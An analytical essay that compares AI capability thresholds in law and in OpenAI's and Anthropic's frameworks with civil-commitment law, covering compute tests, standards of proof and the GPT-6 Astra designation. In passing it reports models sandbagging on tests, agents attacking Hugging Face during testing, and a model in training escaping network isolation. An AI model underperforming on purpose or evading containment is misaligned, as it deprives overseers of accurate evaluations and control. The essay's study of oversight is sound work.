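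Colb (2002), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Kansas v. Crane*, argues that the test hardly narrows the group, because most people who offend repeatedly despite punishment have some trouble controlling their impulses, and a jury could honestly find this about almost any of them. Officials seem to have expected little change. A spokeswoman for California's attorney general thought the state's existing definition of mental disorder already came close to meeting the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Tightens Rules for Confining Sex Offenders*.

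### Compute and revenue tests

AI laws use filters that are much easier to apply. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and 10^25 means 1 followed by 25 zeros.

| Law | Models covered | Developers covered | Can evidence of capability change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | No revenue test | Yes, in either direction |
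| California SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Strictest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | No |

The last row relies on *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, in which Maldonado writes that New York adopted California's language in March 2026 and that Illinois matches it. New York's original test also required the compute to have cost at least $100 million.

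In the EU, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and any model above the compute threshold is presumed to have them, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The definitions in California's law do not let a developer contest its model's classification or a regulator designate a model below the threshold.

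Both laws also require a model to be general. California's law applies only to foundation models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the definition because it can do only one kind of task.

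This could leave a serious gap in biology. A model trained only on genomes, like those researchers have used to design viruses that infect bacteria, would probably fall outside both laws however much compute it used. GPT-Rosalind-6, by contrast, has the same weights as a general model, so its focus on biology should not exempt it.

### A model just below California's line

According to the European Commission, compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the number of training examples. For language models, engineers usually estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

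Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is nearly ten times the EU threshold but 4 percent below California's. It would have crossed the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the way through training.

If the developer then adds 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP and the model becomes a frontier model. *California SB 53* (2025) counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Later training of just over 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 4 percent of the original run, would be enough to cross the threshold. If the developer planned this training from the start, the law covers the developer sooner, because a frontier developer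 includes anyone who has begun training such a model and intends to use enough compute.

Whether a model this close to the threshold is covered can depend on how its developer counts compute. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task before the training program adjusts it. If the attempts took 70 percent of the extra compute and the developer counted only the adjustments, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. California's wording seems broad enough to include the attempts, but it does not mention them.

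Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used 100 billion per token, the estimate for the original run would fall to 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Even with the reinforcement learning included, the model would then be far below California's threshold, though still above the EU's.

### Models that the tests miss

A compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, and training a model that can give a novice serious help with a weapon now takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A year later, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold. After three years, it would take about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold as well.

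The EU's capability test might not solve this problem. It compares a model with the most advanced ones, and after three years those would probably be far better than this model. The model could then fall outside the definition even though it was as dangerous as before. A moving baseline for uplift has the same flaw.

Distillation is a quicker way to get below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original act covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that the amendments removed them. In California, the larger model's compute would probably not count, because training a new model on another's answers is not clearly a modification of that other model. The EU's guidelines treat smaller versions of a general-purpose model as general-purpose too,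 according to Technology's Legal Edge, but this alone does not place them in the systemic-risk category.

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from either law. California's definition of deployment includes letting other people copy or modify a model. The EU exempts some open-source models from transparency duties, but not those with systemic risk.

People who download and change a model's weights are harder to cover. For example, a start-up might use 10^22 FLOP to strip the safety training from a published model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The altered model is still above California's compute threshold because the original training run counts. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute. On a literal reading, the start-up does not meet this condition, so the law gives it no duties as a frontier developer.

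OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly addresses this problem. Publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new assessment, and OpenAI recommends fine-tuning a model during testing if it plans to publish the weights. The framework also covers distilled models that are much more capable than expected.

The laws differ most for models that stay inside the company. The EU's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it may not cover a model that never leaves the company. California's law can apply once training starts, and it covers risks from internal use. California's approach is better here, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's framework also covers important agents that only its employees use.

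### Developers below the revenue line

California calls a frontier developer "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company counts as large. An independent start-up with $3 billion from investors but only $40 million in revenue does not, however capable its models are. If its revenue rose to $900 million in 2027, it would become large in January 2028. Until then it would have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but would not have to publish a safety framework.

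Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because an attacker gains just as much from a start-up's model as from an equally capable one made by a large company. The compute test already exempts most smaller companies behind the frontier, which legislators reasonably wanted to avoid burdening. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations probably has tens of millions of dollars to spend on computing, and could afford to write a safety framework.

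As computing gets cheaper, smaller organisations will be able to cross the compute threshold. This will make the revenue test easier to defend on grounds of cost, but the test will also exempt more developers of powerful models. California acknowledges in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

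### The case for compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and so can find out which laws will apply and prepare for them. A capability test, by contrast, requires a finished or nearly finished model, and its result depends on the testers' skill. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability but considers it the most suitable approach at present. It argues that nobody can precisely list every capability a general-purpose model must have, and that many developers need a test that is simple to check.

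California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can apply a definition before training, how complicated it is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is fairly simple, and developers can apply it before training. Outsiders usually have to estimate a model's compute unless the developer discloses it, but verifying the results of confidential capability tests would be even harder.

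Maldonado objects that the thresholds have no strong technical basis. President Biden's administration introduced the 10^26 figure in a 2023 executive order, before any model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule meant for a handful of systems would cover many more. Training compute is also a weaker guide to the capabilities of newer reasoning models, which do much of their computing when they answer a question.

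A threshold that covers many models is not a problem in itself. If 200 models could each help a novice make a weapon, a law that covered only the five most advanced would miss 195 of them. Broad coverage is much harder to justify if most of the models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, because their developers would bear the cost of compliance for little benefit.

Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal centre for AI standards develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would identify dangerous models more accurately, but a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law applied. It would be better to keep compute as the first filter and let a regulator add a smaller model if there is evidence that it is dangerous. The EU can already do this, though its power would work better if it compared a model with a fixed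 level of danger rather than with the leading models.

The EU can also update its threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can amend it directly to reflect better algorithms or hardware, whereas California's department can only recommend changes to legislators.

### The capabilities that OpenAI tracks

A company's own framework can cover models that these laws miss. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. It does not use the laws' compute thresholds. If it is unclear whether the framework applies, a group of OpenAI's leaders makes the final decision.

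But the framework sets thresholds only for certain kinds of capability. OpenAI tracks a kind of capability most closely if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** analysts can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario would cause harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe.
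- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it has begun.

Requiring that a risk be measurable can exclude a serious danger because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI sets no threshold for nuclear weapons, for example, partly because much of the necessary expertise is classified and the company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It placed them in a second group, called Research Categories, along with a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The company studies these risks and may set thresholds for them later. This is a reasonable compromise, but until then a model can't be designated High or Critical, and restricted as a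 result, for these capabilities alone.

Persuasion is in neither group. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. In the framework, OpenAI says that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria but does not specify which ones they fail.

OpenAI's criteria suit explosions and epidemics better than damage to political institutions. Severity is probably the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet. Suppose a group uses a model to run thousands of fake accounts and persuades 1 percent of voters to switch sides in an election decided by 1 percentage point. This would reverse the result and might be impossible to undo, but it would not directly kill anyone, and the damage would be hard to price. The group might also have achieved the same result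 with human workers in 2021, though at a much higher cost.

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice later in 2025, when version 3.0 of its framework added a level for harmful manipulation. This level covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two companies therefore disagree about which dangers deserve a threshold, even before they test any model.

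European rules have since made OpenAI consider harmful manipulation again. The EU's code of practice lists it as a systemic risk, and so does OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with such rules. However, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has set no risk tiers for it, although it has set three for cyberattacks.

OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after deployment may work better than testing it beforehand. This is a good argument for a model that runs on its own computers, because an influence operation's effect depends on how many accounts it uses and whom it reaches, and a test before release can't easily reproduce those conditions. The argument does not work for a model whose weights the developer publishes, because the developer can no longer see how people use it.

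## How a threshold is judged to have been met

Under the voluntary frameworks, the company that built a model decides whether it meets the definition of danger, and the company does not have to convince anyone outside it. In commitment law, by contrast, a judge or jury hears evidence before deciding whether a person meets the definition, and the law sets how sure they must be.

### The standard of proof for commitment

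Police in Texas arrested Frank Addington in December 1975 for threatening his mother, who then asked a court to commit him indefinitely. The state had already committed him temporarily seven times and indefinitely three times. At a six-day jury trial, it presented evidence of threats against his parents, assaults in hospital and damage to property, and two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous. Addington admitted that he was mentally ill and did not contest the facts, disputing only the prediction that he would be dangerous.

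In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how strong a state's evidence must be to confine someone indefinitely. The trial judge had told the jurors to rely on "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence". Addington wanted the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the Texas Supreme Court thought the state only had to show that its case was more likely true than not. The U.S. Supreme Court chose a standard between these two, "clear and convincing" evidence. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the person facing confinement has much more to lose from a mistake than the state does, so the two should not share the risk of error equally.

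Burger rejected the criminal standard because a criminal jury decides whether someone did a particular act, whereas a finding of danger depends on how psychiatrists interpret the facts. He doubted that a state could ever prove such a finding beyond reasonable doubt. He also thought doctors, relatives and friends would have many chances to correct a mistaken commitment. That correction can fail, as it did for Kenneth Donaldson, who was kept in a Florida hospital for nearly 15 years.

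The doubt about proof also seems overstated, since Kansas convinced a jury beyond reasonable doubt that Leroy Hendricks met its definition of a sexually violent predator. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the Court should have required the criminal standard and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislators. But Hendricks had offended over several decades. Among people with shorter records, the criminal standard would probably free many more who are dangerous.

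A standard of proof is separate from the amount of risk a statute requires. A jury could be certain that a man has a 30 percent chance of attacking someone. That would not be enough to confine him under Washington's law on sexually violent predators, which requires future violence to be more likely than not. If a statute required only "a danger", the jury would have to decide whether 30 percent is enough.

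### How well tools predict violence

Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 will be violent, and that a test is right 80 percent of the time both for them and for everyone else. It correctly flags 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 people flagged, or 31 percent, will be violent. The test is much better at identifying harmless people, since only 20 of the 740 people it does not flag will be violent.

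Some real tools come close to this accuracy. *The predictive validity of the V-RISK-10 and BVC among involuntarily admitted patients* reports that a short checklist was 80 percent accurate in both groups at predicting physical violence before discharge. But the researchers calculated the best cut-off score from their own results, which usually makes a tool look more accurate than it will be with new patients.

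*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), the best-known review of such tools, is less encouraging. It tested nine widely used tools by combining 73 samples, with 24,847 people in 13 countries. Studies followed people for about four years on average. The tools designed to predict violence rated 92 percent of those who became violent as moderate or high risk, but also gave that rating to 64 percent of those who did not. In the median sample, 41 percent of the people rated moderate or high risk became violent, compared with 9 percent of those rated low risk.

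The 41 percent figure depends heavily on how many people in the samples became violent, which was 32 percent in the median sample for these tools. If a court used equally accurate tools on the group of 1,000, where only 10 percent will be violent, it would flag 668 people, of whom only 92 (14 percent) would be violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support using these tools alone to decide on detention or release. They could get detailed results for only about a quarter of the samples they sought, though the missing samples seemed to show similar accuracy.

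A more recent review found little sign of improvement. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) examined 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals, and pooled results for four tools that predict violent reoffending. Given a random pair of people, one who reoffended violently and one who did not, these tools score the first higher between 64 and 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

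Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because of weak analysis. Only one study checked whether the predicted probabilities matched what happened. Nearly all the studies counted only violence that appeared in criminal records, so some people whom the tools seemed to flag wrongly may have been violent without being caught.

There is even less evidence for ordinary civil commitment. According to *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, researchers have mostly tested these tools on offenders and patients in secure hospitals. Judges also hear about a person's history and circumstances, which may improve on a score. But clinicians adopted structured tools partly because several studies had found little support for unaided clinical opinion.

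### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the analysis behind each threshold and recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the group "may" review decisions on whether a model's protections are sufficient at each stage of development, which leaves it unclear which decisions the group must review.

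*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which works on these assessments. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic explains its decisions in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Company experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

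Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. This is a useful check, since many of them could recognise a misleading account of a test. But they work for the company, and many presumably own shares in it. Nobody in either company's procedure has the job of arguing that a model is dangerous, whereas in a commitment hearing a lawyer for the state argues that the person is.

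### How developers test for a capability

Developers can't safely have people make a weapon to test whether a model helps them, so they use proxy tests, such as virology exams or simulated computer networks. These tests can overstate or understate the danger. A model may know the theory but be unable to guide someone through laboratory work, a gap that also appeared in the trial by Hong and colleagues. A model may also fail an exam on details that an attacker doesn't need.

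OpenAI runs quick tests that it can repeat for frequent releases, and occasionally runs deeper studies to check that the quick tests still measure what they should. In a deeper study, people may attempt a task with and without the model, or specialists may question the model and grade its answers. These studies are slower and more expensive, so a company that frequently releases models has to rely on quick tests it may not have checked recently.

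Testers also have to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A model might solve 20 percent of a set of problems when a tester simply asks, and 50 percent with a search tool and several tries. The second figure is more relevant if an attacker could do the same. Anthropic used to require that 1 percent of computing power go to elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced this with a requirement to match the effort expected of potential attackers. The newer rule better reflects what attackers could do with the model, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has followed it.

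A model may also do worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this because it recognises the test. Under OpenAI's framework, testers can either find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. If a model scored 40 percent and testers thought its real ability was between 55 and 70 percent, they would assume 70 percent.

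Evaluators sometimes find signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI therefore also measures how reliably its monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, since an intention to cheat is easier to catch when the model writes it down. Evaluators can't compare a new model's answers with a history of behaviour outside the tests, as a psychiatrist can with a patient who may be hiding violent thoughts.

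When a test clears a model, the reliability of that result depends partly on how common the dangerous capability is. Suppose a test is right for 80 percent of models that have the capability and 80 percent of models that lack it. If one in ten new models has the capability, about 3 percent of the models the test clears will have it. If half of new models have it, the figure is 20 percent. Nobody knows the real share, but it presumably rises as models improve, so a reassuring result from the same test would become less reliable each year.

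### What a run of failures can rule out

If a model fails a dangerous task in all ten attempts, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate is below about 26 percent, but they cannot rule out a rate just under that. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 26 percent.

If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 1 percent. For large numbers of attempts with no successes, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attempts. If an expert needs an hour to grade each attempt, grading even 300 would take nearly eight weeks of full-time work.

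A success rate of 1 percent can be dangerous, because an attacker who could make 100 attempts unnoticed would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Most thresholds do not specify a success rate, so testers cannot work out how many failures would show that a model falls below them.

These limits also apply only to the test conditions. The 300 failures provide much less reassurance if someone later finds a better prompt or gives the model better tools, and almost none if the model was deliberately underperforming.

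The same calculation applies to a patient who has spent ten weeks on a ward without violence. If each week is independent, his record is compatible with a weekly risk of up to 26 percent. But that possibility isn't enough for a court to commit him, since the state has to prove that he is dangerous.

### Designating a model as a precaution

Developers can apply a threshold's safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes stronger security for the model's weights and filters to block help with weapons. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for such help, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

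From October 2024, Anthropic's policy placed the burden of proof on the company, requiring a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold rather than a pass on tests chosen in advance. A company that can't make this case has to act as though the model might have crossed the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other tools to carry out tasks. It treated the system as High for biological and chemical capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

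Commitment law normally puts the burden of proof on the state. The closest equivalent to a precautionary designation is the rule applied to Jones, who had to prove after his insanity verdict that he should be released. Even in his case, a court had first found that he committed a crime.

Precaution is much easier to justify for a model, because the usual result is extra safeguards and some inconvenience for users. It also lets a company release a model without waiting for experiments that might take months. However, a precautionary designation doesn't tell the public whether the model is dangerous.

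A company has more reason to wait for firm evidence when designating a model would have burdensome consequences. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development of a model at the Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI first said that GPT-6 Astra might reach that threshold, then designated it as Critical after gathering more evidence. A drafter who wants precautionary designations at the highest level could require temporary restrictions as soon as a company has serious doubts about whether a model has reached it, and reserve the full restrictions for a confirmed finding.

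OpenAI has proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. That is a large gap, because a burden of proof has little force if developers themselves decide whether they have met it.

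### An assessment of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, and two other researchers then checked the scores for consistency.

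| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of all twelve | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 20% | 75% |

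The other seven companies scored between 8 percent (Cohere) and 18 percent (Microsoft and Amazon). The last column shows the score a company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. The gap is widest for governance, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting a competitor's existing rules.

Several of the companies' lowest scores are for how they judge whether a threshold has been met. Most of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for setting numerical thresholds. Five scored zero for explaining how they bring out a model's full ability, and seven scored zero on internal audit. None promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The researchers also found that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

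These scores measure how well a company documents its commitments and do not show how safe its models are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good but undocumented practices would score badly, and that a company that had set its thresholds far too high could still score well on them. Some scores depend on the researchers' judgement. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

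The scores for Anthropic apply to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The newer version adds Risk Reports and outside review but contains fewer firm commitments on safeguards, so its score could be higher or lower.

### What outside evaluators can check

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with such access can examine unreleased models and internal records, and compare a company's conclusions with its evidence. METR, for example, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and was able to measure an acceleration that was hard to see in the company's public models.

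Outside reviewers still depend on what the company shows them. The review of the Hugging Face attack, for example, was limited to one week. According to InfoCom, outsiders can't verify the perplexity scores that OpenAI published as a possible basis for shared thresholds, because the scores come from OpenAI's internal code.

Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers more definite rights. They receive a Risk Report with almost nothing removed, then publish their views on its reasoning, its conclusions and the company's reasons for keeping parts of it secret. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

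But an outside review is compulsory only if the trust requests one, or if the report both covers a model that the company itself has concluded crosses the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. It is unclear whether Anthropic's statement to investors in November 2026 makes a review compulsory, because the rule refers to a model and the statement concerned the company's overall pace.

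Reviewers also cannot block a release. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report, and the models it covers may already be in use by then. The company says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

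## What follows when a threshold is crossed

How much a dangerous-capability threshold restricts a company depends on what the company must do when a model crosses it. Suppose two companies both rate a model as dangerous if it can attack well-protected systems on its own. When a model meets that definition, one company must stop training it, while the other only has to write a report about it.

Under commitment law, a person who meets the threshold is usually confined in a hospital, though a court can often order supervised treatment instead. In New York, Kendra's Law lets a court order a person to follow a treatment plan while living at home, at first for up to a year. If the person stops complying, a doctor can send them to a hospital, which may hold them for up to 72 hours while it decides whether to admit them.

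Civil commitment must also end when the grounds for it no longer exist. California's 180-day commitment expires unless the state petitions again, and Kansas had to prove its case against Leroy Hendricks every year. Under *Foucha*, a state must release a patient acquitted by reason of insanity once he is no longer mentally ill.

Under frontier safety frameworks, a developer reviews the safeguards around a model that has crossed a threshold, because the safeguards can change while the model keeps its capability. A model that can find unknown software flaws, for example, will still be able to find them next year. This differs from a court's review of a patient considered dangerous, which examines the patient because they may have recovered.

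| | Civil commitment | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the restriction | A court | The company | The company |
| Restriction | Confinement or supervised treatment | Safeguards before release, and security controls | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt until the company has specified them |
| What ends it | The person no longer meets the definition, or the order expires | The company finds that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | The same |

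### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. On August 7, 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* points out that this finding was preliminary and not yet a designation.

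OpenAI planned to slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access.

By August 18, some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but OpenAI still had "a significant number of workloads" on pause. It moved safety research to the more secure systems first. It had also introduced monitoring that checks a model's internal activity at every token it produces and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The monitoring adds about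 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI designated Astra Critical on September 1. In one test, the company gave Astra recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the model also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an assessment led by experts, it built a complete attack on a hardened browser. The attack could run commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file.

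In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so the public learned of the model's danger rating, the company's highest, and its planned release on the same day. OpenAI began the rollout on September 3 with a limited set of organisations. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company promised paying ChatGPT users access over the following days. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

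Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

Safeguards also do not stop everything. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past refusal fell by about four fifths, to 8.5 percent. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of getting past refusal, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to catch such attackers, including classifiers that screen requests and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

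### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never announced a complete halt to work on Astra.

OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened and tested protections against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It says these safeguards were in place by the time it designated Astra, so it no longer had any reason to halt.

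This is a plausible reading of "until", but it lets a company that suspects a model is Critical avoid the halt by delaying the designation. The company can keep working on the model while it builds the safeguards, and designate it only when the safeguards are ready. OpenAI took 25 days to move from suspicion to designation. During that time some work on Astra continued, and on August 28 the company restarted a large training run for future versions of the model.

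On a stricter reading, the framework ties the halt to what a model can do, so the halt should have begun on August 7 if Astra already had the capability. A complete halt would also have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to design its safeguards. The partial pause therefore seems to serve the rule's purpose better, though it fits its wording less well. A rule that imposed temporary restrictions on any suspected Critical model would avoid this problem, provided it exempted safety research and testing under strict isolation.

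The word "specified" is also weak, because a company can specify a safeguard without building it. OpenAI did build its safeguards, but its September publication mostly described aims. For example, OpenAI requires the safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to attack hardened systems, but sets no maximum failure rate. AI Lab Watch had made this objection in 2025, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

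Later that month, an incident led OpenAI to a fuller halt than the Critical rating had. On September 20, a model in training got around its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to its November account.

### GPT-6 Cyber and its vetted customers

On November 5 OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA reports that OpenAI first gave it only to a small group of vetted customers, through an access programme called Daybreak Red, and planned to extend it to all the programme's approved customers within weeks. OpenAI said the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker rated high severity, and had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588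 of them previously unknown.

The same Critical rating therefore led to two different restrictions, so the rating alone does not determine who can use a model. Many people can use Astra with its most dangerous abilities blocked, while far fewer can use GPT-6 Cyber, which has to perform dangerous tasks to be useful.

Vetting customers protects the public only if those customers keep their accounts secure. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a thief or dishonest employee takes control of a given customer's access. With 20 customers, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 2 percent, but with 500 it is about 39 percent. A company that expands access in steps should therefore reassess the total risk at each step, even if every new customer is as trustworthy as the last.

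The case for releasing such a model is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the maintainers of Linux. But the benefit depends on how quickly people install the fixes, since an attacker can study a published patch to learn what the flaw was.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow for the possibility that competitors will be less careful. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause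 drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards can do less to reduce the danger when a rival's model is unprotected. This is only partly true, because weakening OpenAI's safeguards can still let more attackers succeed. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of 1,000 attackers, and a rival's stop 60 percent. If everyone whom OpenAI stops then tries the rival's model, 50 attackers succeed with OpenAI's model and 380 with the rival's, or 430 in all. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards so that they stopped only 61 percent, they would still be stronger than the rival's, but 390 attackers would succeed with OpenAI's model and 244 with the rival's, or 634 in all.

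The example assumes that the two companies' safeguards fail independently and that each attacker tries each model once. OpenAI's safeguards would reduce the overall risk unless attackers could keep trying the rival's model until they succeeded. The condition about overall risk should therefore block most reductions in safeguards, but OpenAI judges whether the condition is met. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves its own.

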